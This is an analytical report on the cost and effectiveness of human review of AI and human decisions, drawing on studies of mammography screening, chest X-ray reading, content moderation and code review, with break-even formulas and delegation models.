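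### When software takes the easy items

Automation changes the average item, because software usually handles the easiest ones. Suppose that 77% of cases take 20 seconds each and 23% take 80 seconds, so the average is 33.8 seconds. If software takes over all the easy cases, people have 77% fewer cases but save only 46% of their time:

> share of time saved = share of cases removed × time per easy case ÷ average time per case
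>
> 0.77 × 20 ÷ 33.8 = 0.46

The remaining cases take 80 seconds on average. A reviewer who used to finish 107 cases an hour now finishes 45, despite working at the same pace. If the manager kept the old hourly target, the reviewer would have only 34 seconds per case.

Germany's PRAIM study allows the same calculation with measured times. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI-supported group as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the rest. If nobody read the examinations tagged normal, radiologists would save 46% of their reading time, but the average time per examination read would rise from about 50 seconds to 67.

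Skipping these examinations would also remove a quarter of the consensus conferences, each of which requires at least three radiologists. The programme would miss 20 of the 1,679 cancers it found in that group. The examinations tagged normal had a median reading time of 16 seconds but a mean of 39, so some must have taken far longer.

Chest X-rays show a smaller difference between easy and hard cases. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists reading 18,680 X-rays, with AI results shown for two months and hidden for two. When the results were hidden, readings took an average of 13.1 seconds if the AI had found nothing and 18.4 seconds if it had found an abnormality. The overall average of 14.8 seconds implies that the AI had found nothing in about 68% of the X-rays.

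| | Cases removed | Time per easy case → hard case | Reading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 77% | 20 → 80 seconds | 46% |
| Mammograms, PRAIM | 59% | 39 → 67 seconds | 46% |
| Chest X-rays, read without AI | 68% | 13.1 → 18.4 seconds | 60% |

The share of cases removed is thus a poor measure of the saving unless easy and hard cases take similar times.

AI can also speed up the easy readings that people still do. When the radiologists in the chest X-ray study could see that the AI had found nothing, their average reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When the AI had found something, seeing its results did not change their speed. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, a study of tomosynthesis, AI cut reading time by 11% overall but by 30% for the examinations it scored as least suspicious. PRAIM's radiologists could also see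 which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, so they had probably made part of this time saving already.

The saving is much smaller where few items are easy. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that AI could safely set aside half of the normal X-rays, but only 29% of the X-rays were normal. The researchers reported a 15% reduction in workload, measured by the number of X-rays. If a normal X-ray took 13.1 seconds to read and an abnormal one took 18.4, the saving in time would be about 11%.

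Reading is also only part of the work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme spent their time in 2024 in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. They assumed one minute for each reading and an hour for each woman who came back for further tests. Reading took 6.5 person-years, consensus meetings 2.9 and follow-up assessments 6.2. Assessing the 3.2% of women who came back therefore took about 40% of the total time.

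Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years. If the AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessments would take an extra 4.6 person-years and the programme would need more radiologists than before. The saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. This break-even rate is approximate because it assumes an hour per assessment, which is based on the centres' schedules rather than measured times.

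### Why people miss rare targets

Removing easy items also makes problems more common among those that remain. In PRAIM's AI-supported group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women overall, but 15.7 per 1,000 among those whose images the AI had not tagged as normal. This could affect accuracy because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

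*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises the best-known laboratory test, by Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Psychologists usually explain the effect with two thresholds. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they decide that something is a target, and they give up the search sooner. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, shows why giving up sooner can be reasonable. Suppose that a target is present with probability π, and a searcher has checked a share p of the places where it could be without finding it. The chance that it is in the unchecked places is (1 − p)π, and the chance that there is no target at all is 1 − π. Those are the only two possibilities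 left, so:

> probability that a target is still there = (1 − p)π ÷ (1 − pπ)

Suppose a searcher stops when the probability that an image contains a target they haven't found falls to 5%. They have to check 95% of the places if half of all images contain a target, but only 53% if a tenth of them do. If no more than 5% of images contain a target, the searcher doesn't need to look at all. Cancer prevalence in screening is below 1%, so radiologists must be using a much stricter rule.

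Fanshawe applied the formula to two experiments by Reed and colleagues. In each, 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays under different instructions. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal X-ray when told that 30% were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 73% were. Expectations alone roughly doubled the time spent on the same image. In Fanshawe's model, these times correspond to searching about half of the image in the first case and more than 90% in the second. The model assumes that radiologists search at a steady speed and never overlook an abnormality in a place they have checked.

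The laboratory evidence is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. The shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Few working reviewers get feedback this quickly, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect in practice.

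### Tests with radiologists

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% in the session. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were not unusually hard to see.

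The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, but it may also have made them more willing to call an image suspicious.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift in Sweden. They gave mammograms from ordinary screening to other radiologists, in a set where half of the women had cancer. Sensitivity rose from 61% in the original screening to 81% in this set, and specificity fell from 98% to 67%. The second group of radiologists had no earlier images or medical history to consult, which probably explains some of the extra false alarms.

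These results suggest that AI triage could make radiologists more willing to recall women, because cancers would be more common in the images they still read. The change would probably be much smaller than in the Swedish study. PRAIM's rule would raise prevalence from 0.6% to 1.6%, far below the Swedish study's 50%, and Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence produced larger shifts.

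Some studies have found no effect on accuracy. A laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, cited by Evans and colleagues, found that prevalence did not change radiologists' overall ability to separate diseased from healthy cases. A reanalysis later found that their confidence ratings had shifted, so the result is compatible with a change in threshold. According to a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found that radiologists looked for longer when they expected more disease but were no more accurate. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues on recognising cancerous blood cells, in which neither novices nor experts shifted their thresholds significantly unless they received feedback. The clinical evidence supports a real effect, but it does not establish a miss rate that an employer could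 apply to its own reviewers.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

When a person checks an AI system's work, the targets are the AI's mistakes, which become rarer as the system improves. The table applies Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory miss rates to 1,000 AI decisions, at the $1.30 per review used earlier, and leaves out false alarms.

| AI decisions that are wrong | Mistakes | Missed by the reviewer | Caught | Review cost per mistake caught |
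|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 35 | 465 | $2.80 |
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 84 | $15 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 | $186 |

Most of the increase in cost comes from having fewer mistakes to find. If the reviewer still missed only 7% when 1% of decisions were wrong, each mistake caught would cost $140. The prevalence effect adds the other $46. The prevalence effect also reduces the benefit of a better AI system. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of mistakes falls by 90%, but the number that get past the reviewer falls by only 81%.

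People can miss an AI system's mistakes even when those mistakes are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a "silent" bug in two. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions, but they still missed the silent bug in 43 of 71 attempts. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

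Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the bug, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed bugs. As with the mammograms, an employer could not identify the difficult items from the time people spent on them, because the reviews that missed the bug were shorter on average.

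A recent failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. When a silent bug came right after a task with a visible failure, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may account for some of that improvement.

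An AI system can also lead reviewers to dismiss a correct suspicion. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists reread the mammograms with the AI results, they changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. Radiologists are not perfectly consistent and would have changed some of these readings without AI, but the imbalance suggests that the AI strongly influenced them.

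One remedy is to plant known mistakes among the real items so that mistakes seem more common. Adding 100 planted mistakes to the 1,000 decisions in the last row of the table would raise prevalence to about 10% and cost $130. At the laboratory miss rates, the reviewer would catch 1.4 more of the ten real mistakes, at about $93 per additional mistake caught.

False alarms could easily outweigh that benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated breast screening task in which planted targets helped participants find more real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. In the example, the same increase would produce about 130 extra false alarms for those 1.4 catches.

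Feedback that emphasises misses may also help. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the prevalence effect and made participants too ready to report cancer. Even if planted mistakes do not improve accuracy, an employer can use them to measure a reviewer's sensitivity. An audit of ordinary decisions can seldom do this when mistakes are rare.

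### When only some people can do the review

Hard items can take longer to review and also cost more per minute. In British screening services that let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, an arbitration by one radiologist costs about 13 times as much as a radiographer's reading. The arbitration takes about five times as long, and the radiologist's salary is two and a half times as high.

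Experts are not necessarily faster. In Singapore, consultants took an average of 81 seconds to read a mammogram without AI, compared with 58 for senior residents and 70 for junior residents (*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*). An expert may still be worth the price if they find more, as the two breast specialists did in the Dutch study of second readings.

Skill also mattered in the coding experiment. Self-described beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the silent bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If advanced programmers and beginners took equally long, an advanced programmer could earn 3.4 times as much per hour as a beginner and still cost no more per bug caught. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and none of them reviewed a large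 or unfamiliar codebase, so the experiment cannot establish what a senior engineer is worth. In a company, the person who understands a particular part of the code may also be the person whose time is hardest to replace.

For moderators, the scarce skill is often a language, and a rare language can raise the cost per item even if everyone earns the same wage. At $18 an hour, a moderator who reviews 200 posts in an eight-hour shift costs 72 cents a post. If only 50 posts a day arrive in the moderator's language and there is no other work, each post costs $2.88. An employer can fill the idle time with posts in a second language, but only if the moderator knows the slang and local politics well enough to judge those posts.

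## When checking an item is worth its cost

Checking an item is worth the cost when the review is expected to prevent a loss greater than the cost of the review. Based on the figures in the earlier sections, human review of AI-labelled videos costs about $7.50 per mistake removed, a second mammogram reading costs about £7,300 per extra cancer found, and code review costs roughly $250 to $2,100 per defect.

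### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI system gets an item wrong with probability e, and each uncorrected error causes a loss of L. Without review, the expected loss per item is e × L. A review costs c, and the reviewer catches and corrects an error with probability d. The expected cost with review is therefore c + e × (1 − d) × L, and review is the cheaper option when:

> e × d × L > c

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, a $1.30 review is worth its cost when an error costs more than $32.50.

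Simpler versions of the rule leave out d, the share of faults the reviewer catches. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sends an answer to review whenever the probability of a fault exceeds the review cost as a share of the loss. If the probability is 30% and a review costs 20% of the loss, the answer goes to review under this rule, but the review is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches more than two-thirds of the faults. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 15% of the loss on average, which is less than the review costs.

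Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they do this to a share f of the correct ones, and each such mistake also costs L, the rule becomes:

> (e × d − (1 − e) × f) × L > c

In the example, an f of 2% raises the loss above which review pays from $32.50 to about $62. If the AI's error rate is below f ÷ (d + f), which is 2.4% here, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove, so review does harm even if it is free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, that review pays if it lowers the error rate by more than c ÷ L.

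Reviewing an item can also cost more than the reviewer's wages. Bartolucci and Vivo point out in *Queue & AI* (2026) that time spent on one item delays everything behind it in the queue. In their model, a reviewer with a long queue is right to check fewer AI outputs and to check each one less thoroughly.

### Moderation: $7.50 per mistake

Levi and colleagues had people and AI models label 1,500 videos, 823 of which were risky. Gemini-2.0-Flash had a recall of 0.98, so it found about 807 of the risky videos and missed 16. Its precision was 0.84, so it also flagged about 154 videos that weren't risky, for a total of about 170 errors. By the same calculation, the human reviewers missed 25 risky videos and wrongly flagged 16 others, for a total of 41 errors. Having people review every video for $974 therefore prevents about 129 errors, at roughly $7.50 each.

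This calculation treats scores averaged over three categories as if they described a single pool of videos. Calculating errors separately for each category gives 173 for the model and 38 for people, which lowers the cost to about $7.20.

The total also doesn't show that people raised 137 fewer false alarms than the model but missed 8 more risky videos. Replacing the model's decisions with people's makes the outcome worse if a miss does more than about 17 times as much damage as a false alarm. That ratio is sensitive to small errors because it depends on a difference of one percentage point in recall, and it is nearer 25 when calculated from the category scores.

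Levi and colleagues suggest using AI as a first filter before human review. If people checked only the 960 or so videos that Gemini-2.0-Flash flagged, the review would cost about $620. Assuming they judged these videos as accurately as the full set, about 44 errors would remain, and each error averted would cost about $5. However, misses would rise from 16 to about 41, because reviewers would wrongly clear some of the risky videos and nobody would check the videos the model passed.

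### A second mammogram reading: £7,300 per extra cancer

In mammography, the second reader checks the first reader's work, so e is the first reader's rate of missed cancers. Cooper and colleagues followed 1,119,191 women in the English programme. Two readers with arbitration found 9,656 cancers, of which the first readers had flagged 8,783. Including cancers that appeared within three years, the first readers missed about 3,100, or 0.27% of the women screened. The second reading caught 873 of those (28%), or one for every 1,282 readings. At the £4.83 per reading that Wild and colleagues assume, each extra cancer found costs about £6,200.

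The two readers disagreed about roughly 38,500 women. If arbitrating each disagreement costs as much as five readings, the cost per extra cancer rises to about £7,300.

Recalls fell from 58,863 to 45,768, which saved money on follow-up tests. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues put the cost of assessing a recalled woman at £314, a simple average across seven combinations of mammogram, ultrasound and biopsy, four of which include a biopsy. The £314 figure may be too high for the women who avoided recall through arbitration, because most of them were healthy. A mammogram and an ultrasound alone would cost £98.

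| What the calculation includes | Cost per extra cancer found |
|---|---|
| Second reading | £6,200 |
| Second reading and arbitration | £7,300 |
| The same, less £98 for each recall avoided | £5,800 |
| The same, less £314 for each recall avoided | £2,500 |

If assessing a recalled woman cost £484, the second reading would pay for itself before counting any benefit from the extra cancers.

The saving on recalls depends on arbitration. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme without arbitration, in which the second reader found 82 more cancers among 99,013 examinations but recalled 612 more women. At the same English prices, including £314 per recall, each extra cancer found would cost about £8,200.

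*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) reports a cost of €16,684 per extra cancer found in Barcelona. The extra staff time cost €4.62 per woman, close to the English price of a reading, but the second reader found only 11 more cancers in 28,636 examinations, about half the English rate. Extra tests accounted for most of the remaining cost.

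Posso and colleagues doubt that double reading is cost-effective, partly because each additional cancer it finds costs €16,684, twice the average cost of a cancer found by one reader. But a second reading can still be worthwhile if finding one more cancer is worth more than €16,684.

Their data also suggest that second readings may not be most useful where images are hardest to judge. Women attending for the first time have no earlier images for comparison, yet second readings for these women alone found one extra cancer, at a cost of €53,312. The other ten extra cancers were in women who had attended before. With so few cancers, this pattern could be due to chance.

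### Code review: $250 to $2,100 per defect

Nobody has counted the errors in the same set of code changes before and after review. But the break-even rule needs only the product e × d, the share of reviews that find a defect. Dividing the cost of a review by that share gives the cost per defect.

At $98 a review, Google's yield of one bug in 22 reviews works out to about $2,100 per bug, as estimated earlier. In the Cisco study, 39% of the sampled reviews found at least one defect, which would bring the cost down to about $250. That yield is too high for a typical Google change, because Cisco defined defects broadly and its changes were larger. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research finding that 75% of the defects reviewers find make code harder to maintain rather than causing it to malfunction. If the same was true at Cisco, a defect that affects how the program works would cost about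 $1,000 to find. If the cost of a review can be anywhere from $50 to $160, the full range widens to between $130 and $3,500.

*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports that formal inspections found between 0.16 and 6 defects per hour of staff time. At $150 an hour, finding each defect cost $25 to $940. Google's reviewers found about 0.07 bugs an hour, less than half the lowest rate in the survey.

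### The three settings compared

The table converts pounds at an assumed $1.30. Its mammography rows include arbitration but not the savings from fewer recalls.

| Review and errors counted | Cost per item | Errors averted per 1,000 items | Cost per error averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: misses and false alarms | $0.65 | 86 | $7.50 |
| Second mammogram reading: missed cancers and needless recalls | $7.40 | 13 | $555 |
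| Second mammogram reading: missed cancers only | $7.40 | 0.8 | $9,400 |
| Code review: any defect | $98 | 390 | $250 |
| Code review: bugs only | $98 | 45 | $2,100 |

Code review costs 13 times as much per item as a second mammogram reading, but finding a bug costs less than a quarter as much as finding a missed cancer. This is because a code reviewer finds a bug in about one change in 22, while a second reader finds a missed cancer in one examination in 1,282. Cost per item depends mainly on how long a review takes and who does it, while cost per error averted also depends on how common errors are and how many of them the reviewer catches.

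The definition of an error matters just as much. Counting needless recalls as errors cuts a second reading's cost per error from $9,400 to $555, although the readers do the same work.

Each figure in the last column is the smallest loss per error at which that review is worth its cost. The losses differ so much that the ranking does not show which kind of review is the best value. Correcting a false alarm may not be worth $7.50 if the error costs a video's owner a few cents in advertising income. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues value a year of full health at £20,000. At that rate, ignoring treatment costs, a second reading that costs £7,300 per extra cancer found is worth it if finding the cancer at screening gives the woman, on average, a little over four more months of full health.

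### When the AI makes fewer mistakes

The cost per error averted, leaving out false alarms, is c ÷ (e × d). If the AI's error rate halves while c and d stay the same, this cost doubles, because reviewers do the same work and catch half as many errors.

The increase can be steeper if reviewers decide each item afresh instead of correcting the AI's answer, because they then make the same number of mistakes however good the AI is. The table applies both assumptions to the moderation example.

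| Errors by the AI in 1,500 videos | Cost per error averted if review removes 76% of them | Cost per error averted if people always make 41 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Half as many | $15 | $22 |
| A quarter as many | $30 | Over $600 |

An AI that made fewer than 41 errors would do better without these reviewers. The models that Levi and colleagues tested are now obsolete, so the $7.50 figure should not be used to justify reviewing a current model's output.

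The breast screening model by Hill and Roadevin shows a similar effect when a second person joins a team that already misses few cancers. Per 100,000 women invited, adding one human reader to AI alone finds 142 more cancers at screening, at about £90,000 each. Adding a second person finds only 20 more, at about £520,000 each. Both costs are probably far too high because the model uses a price of £25.11 per reading, but even if all the costs were cut to a fifth, each extra cancer found by adding the second person would still cost about £100,000.

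In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that mandatory human review of routine code changes is no longer worth its cost. As AI reviewers catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, while the cost of human review stays the same. The argument is sound, but the paper doesn't estimate e, d or L, so it cannot show that review has already stopped being worth its cost. If the bug yield at Google halved, each bug would cost about $4,300 to find, which would still be worthwhile if the bug would cause $10,000 of damage. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, where L is large.

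Reviewers can offset part of the rising cost by spending less time on each item. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of having found an error after t minutes is 1 − exp(−t ÷ k), where k is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Each extra minute then catches less than the one before, and the reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves:

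> best checking time = k × ln(e ÷ e₀), where e₀ = k ÷ (L − repair time)

Here L is also in minutes, and if the error rate is below e₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an uncaught error loses 600, so e₀ is about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. The time spent per error caught rises from 135 minutes to 214, an increase of 59% instead of 100%. About 0.85% of items still contain an uncaught error, so the quality of the finished work does not improve.

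This only works if reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. In the same example, with an error rate above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra uncaught errors are included. Lijo tested this by having an AI model, rather than human reviewers, check written briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs with an uncaught error rose from zero to 22.5%.

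Another option is to review only the items most likely to be wrong. Under a limited budget, the method in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) sends reviewers the items with the largest expected saving and stops when the next review would cost more than it saves. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested a simpler version on financial documents. When the AI cited its sources and stated its confidence, people needed to review 49% of its output to keep the remaining errors at or below 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. About 5% of the output was wrong. If the unreviewed half contained errors equal to 1% of all output, reviewers who missed nothing would check about 12 items per error found, compared with 19 if they checked everything. The approach would not have worked for summaries of long documents, where the AI's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it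 was right.

### How much depends on the reviewer's catch rate

The probability that a reviewer catches an error is the least measured input, and estimates vary widely. In Wagner's survey, inspections found between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects, with a median of 30%. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports 68% for one organisation's peer inspections. IBM inspections found 82%, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), but that figure excludes defects nobody ever found, so the true rate was probably lower. The most relevant figure for AI-written code is the 39% of silent bugs that participants caught in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

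The next table assumes that 10% of AI-written changes contain a bug and that a review costs $98.

| Catch rate | Cost per bug caught |
|---|---|
| 8.5%, lowest in Wagner's survey | $11,500 |
| 30%, median in Wagner's survey | $3,300 |
| 39%, silent bugs in AI-written code | $2,500 |
| 68%, peer inspections | $1,400 |
| 92.7%, highest in Wagner's survey | $1,060 |

The cost varies by a factor of 11, while plausible review costs vary by a factor of about three. The true difference may be smaller, since the inspections that caught the most defects may also have taken more time.

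The catch rate for second readings of mammograms varies less. It was 28% in England and 41% in Barcelona. The sensitivities in Ridley's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo* imply 34% in Stockholm, and those in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* imply 13% in older Dutch data. If the English catch rate rose from 13% to 41%, the cost per extra cancer found would fall from about £16,000 to about £5,000. The rates differ partly because the studies followed women for different lengths of time.

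*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated American food-assistance payments and varied the catch rate. When people reviewed only the cases the AI had flagged, raising their success rate in correcting errors from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the study's target from 17 to 21. Improving the AI's error detection by the same amount had the same effect. An error is corrected only if the AI flags it and the reviewer then fixes it, so poor review can reduce the benefit of better detection.

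An organisation that already reviews its items does not need to know d to decide whether to continue. It can count how often reviewers correct a real error, which gives e × d, and compare that share with c ÷ L. If reviewers find no real errors in n randomly chosen items, the true share is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Review is unlikely to pay for itself if n exceeds 3L ÷ c. For a $98 code review and a $10,000 bug, that takes about 306 reviews, which cost about $30,000, or three times the loss from one bug.

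The reviewers may have found nothing in 306 reviews because the AI made almost no mistakes, or because it made many that they could not see. In the second case, a slower or more expert review might still be worth paying for. Measuring d is the only way to tell the two cases apart.

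## Delegation models fitted to measured review data

The break-even rule compares review with no review. Delegation models also compare showing the reviewer the AI's answer with withholding it. Researchers have fitted such models to data from chest X-rays and fact-checking. In both settings, showing people the AI's answer added little or nothing once the AI could decide some cases alone.

### Dividing chest X-rays between radiologists and AI

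In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's clinical history, the image with an AI system's predictions, and all three together. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading all 324 cases. An abnormality counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

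By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their answers about 18% closer to its own but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case. Their policy starts from the AI's prediction and chooses between the AI alone, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who can see the prediction. It picks the option with the lowest value of:

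> m × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the dollar cost of a missed finding. Decision loss is measured in units of missed findings, and a false alarm counts as about half a miss. That ratio was inferred from the radiologists' decisions about follow-up. A human reading costs $10, with or without AI, and an AI decision costs nothing. Because nobody knows m, the researchers tried values from $1 to $100,000.

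The main results are for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that can be a sign of pneumonia. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI decides almost every case. As that cost grows, people take over more cases, but never more than 51%, and they handle most of those without AI.

Having radiologists read 100 cases costs $1,000, so at the threshold of $100 per missed finding, they have to prevent the equivalent of ten misses to justify the expense. Unaided radiologists had a decision loss of about 12.4 per 100 cases. On a typical set of cases, the AI's loss would therefore have to exceed 22.4 per 100 before a human reading was worth paying for.

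When a miss is extremely expensive, the $10 price of a reading hardly matters, and the policy uses the most accurate option for each case. That is still the AI for 49% of cases, so accuracy sets the 51% limit, rather than the price of a reading. Leaving those cases to the AI saves an average of $4.90 per case across all cases (49% of $10).

### Why AI help rarely won

When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its predictions made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate without its prediction. A radiologist with AI help was therefore seldom the best choice.

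To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading:

> reported log-odds = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.88 × log-odds from own reading

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. If the two sources of evidence are independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an opacity, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if an opacity is present as if it is absent. Combining the two correctly gives 50%, but the fitted model predicts that the radiologist will report about 30%.

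The second mistake can have the opposite effect. The radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image, so the AI's prediction may be based only on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If so, the prediction adds nothing, and the right answer is still 20%. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence, so they give it too little weight when it is new information and too much when it is not.

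If radiologists combined the information correctly, AI help would be the best option for many more cases. Even then, if each missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

The 4% slowdown with AI matters much less. It added 5.9 seconds to the average reading, which costs 35 cents at $3.60 a minute. The main calculation ignores this difference, and a version that includes it gives similar results. But the slowdown does mean that AI help, which didn't improve accuracy, didn't save time either.

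### What the $10 does and does not settle

Who should decide depends only on the ratio of m to the cost of a reading, so the $100 threshold should be read as ten times that cost. The Boston study of AI-drafted reports recorded 25.8 seconds per X-ray at its start. At the same $3.60 a minute, a reading of that length costs about $1.55, and the threshold would be about $15 if the faster readings were equally accurate.

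A fee for the AI could change whether the system is worth buying, but not who decides each case, because the AI has to make a prediction for every case before the policy can assign any of them. Wild and colleagues' mammography model uses an AI price of £4.72, or about $6.10 at $1.30 to the pound. A fee of that size would more than cancel the $4.90 saving, leaving better accuracy as the only reason to buy the system.

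The policy also handles only one abnormality at a time. If a radiologist still has to read the X-ray for another reason, such as to look for a fracture, letting the AI rule out an opacity saves much less than $10.

When the researchers used the average opinion of other participants as the reference standard instead of the Mount Sinai panel, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The AI's share of cases might be smaller by that standard. CheXpert dates from 2019, so these shares do not show how a hospital should use a current system.

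Finally, the policy assumes that radiologists would be as accurate on the cases the AI leaves them as they were in the experiment. If they know that the AI has taken the clear cases, they may expect more disease and read differently, as radiologists have in studies of prevalence.

### When workers choose how carefully to check

In the chest X-ray policy, a manager or a computer assigns the cases. The model by Huang and colleagues lets workers decide for themselves. A worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking its output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that the task succeeds is:

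> (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The worker succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. The first two terms cover tasks that the worker or the AI gets right at the first attempt. The last term covers tasks where the AI makes a mistake and the worker notices it and redoes the task successfully. The worker notices a mistake with probability φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the worker is at checking. This curve has the same shape as the one in Lijo's model.

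The expected cost is:

> (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The last term is the cost of redoing the task when the worker finds an error.

For any given level of checking, each additional task delegated changes the worker's expected payoff by the same amount, so if delegation is worthwhile, the worker should delegate everything. The best option is therefore to do all the work by hand, delegate it all without checking, or delegate it all and check. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's can abruptly change which option is best.

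The worker's best choice can be bad for the employer. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the worker values success at 14 units more than failure. Delegating without checking therefore loses the worker 1.4 units on average through the lower success rate. If doing the task takes effort worth 2 units, a worker who is poor at checking gains 0.6 units overall by delegating. The employer values success at 26 units more than failure and gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. It loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and saves 0.6 in effort, a net loss of 2 units.

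A better AI can leave the employer worse off, unless the employer can make the worker check its output. Suppose the task takes effort worth only 1 unit, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating without checking, and so switches. The employer then loses 1.3 units and saves 0.3.

### One clinician and 38 cases

Huang and colleagues illustrated the model with Collab-CXR, the dataset from the chest X-ray experiment. In the part they used, 33 clinicians each read 60 cases with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. They worked through the figures for one clinician. A reading counted as a success only if all 14 labels matched the experts'.

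| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, clinician alone | 0.447 | 17 of 38 cases |
| Success rate, AI alone | 0.368 | 14 of 38 cases |
| Success rate, clinician with AI | 0.395 | 15 of 38 cases |
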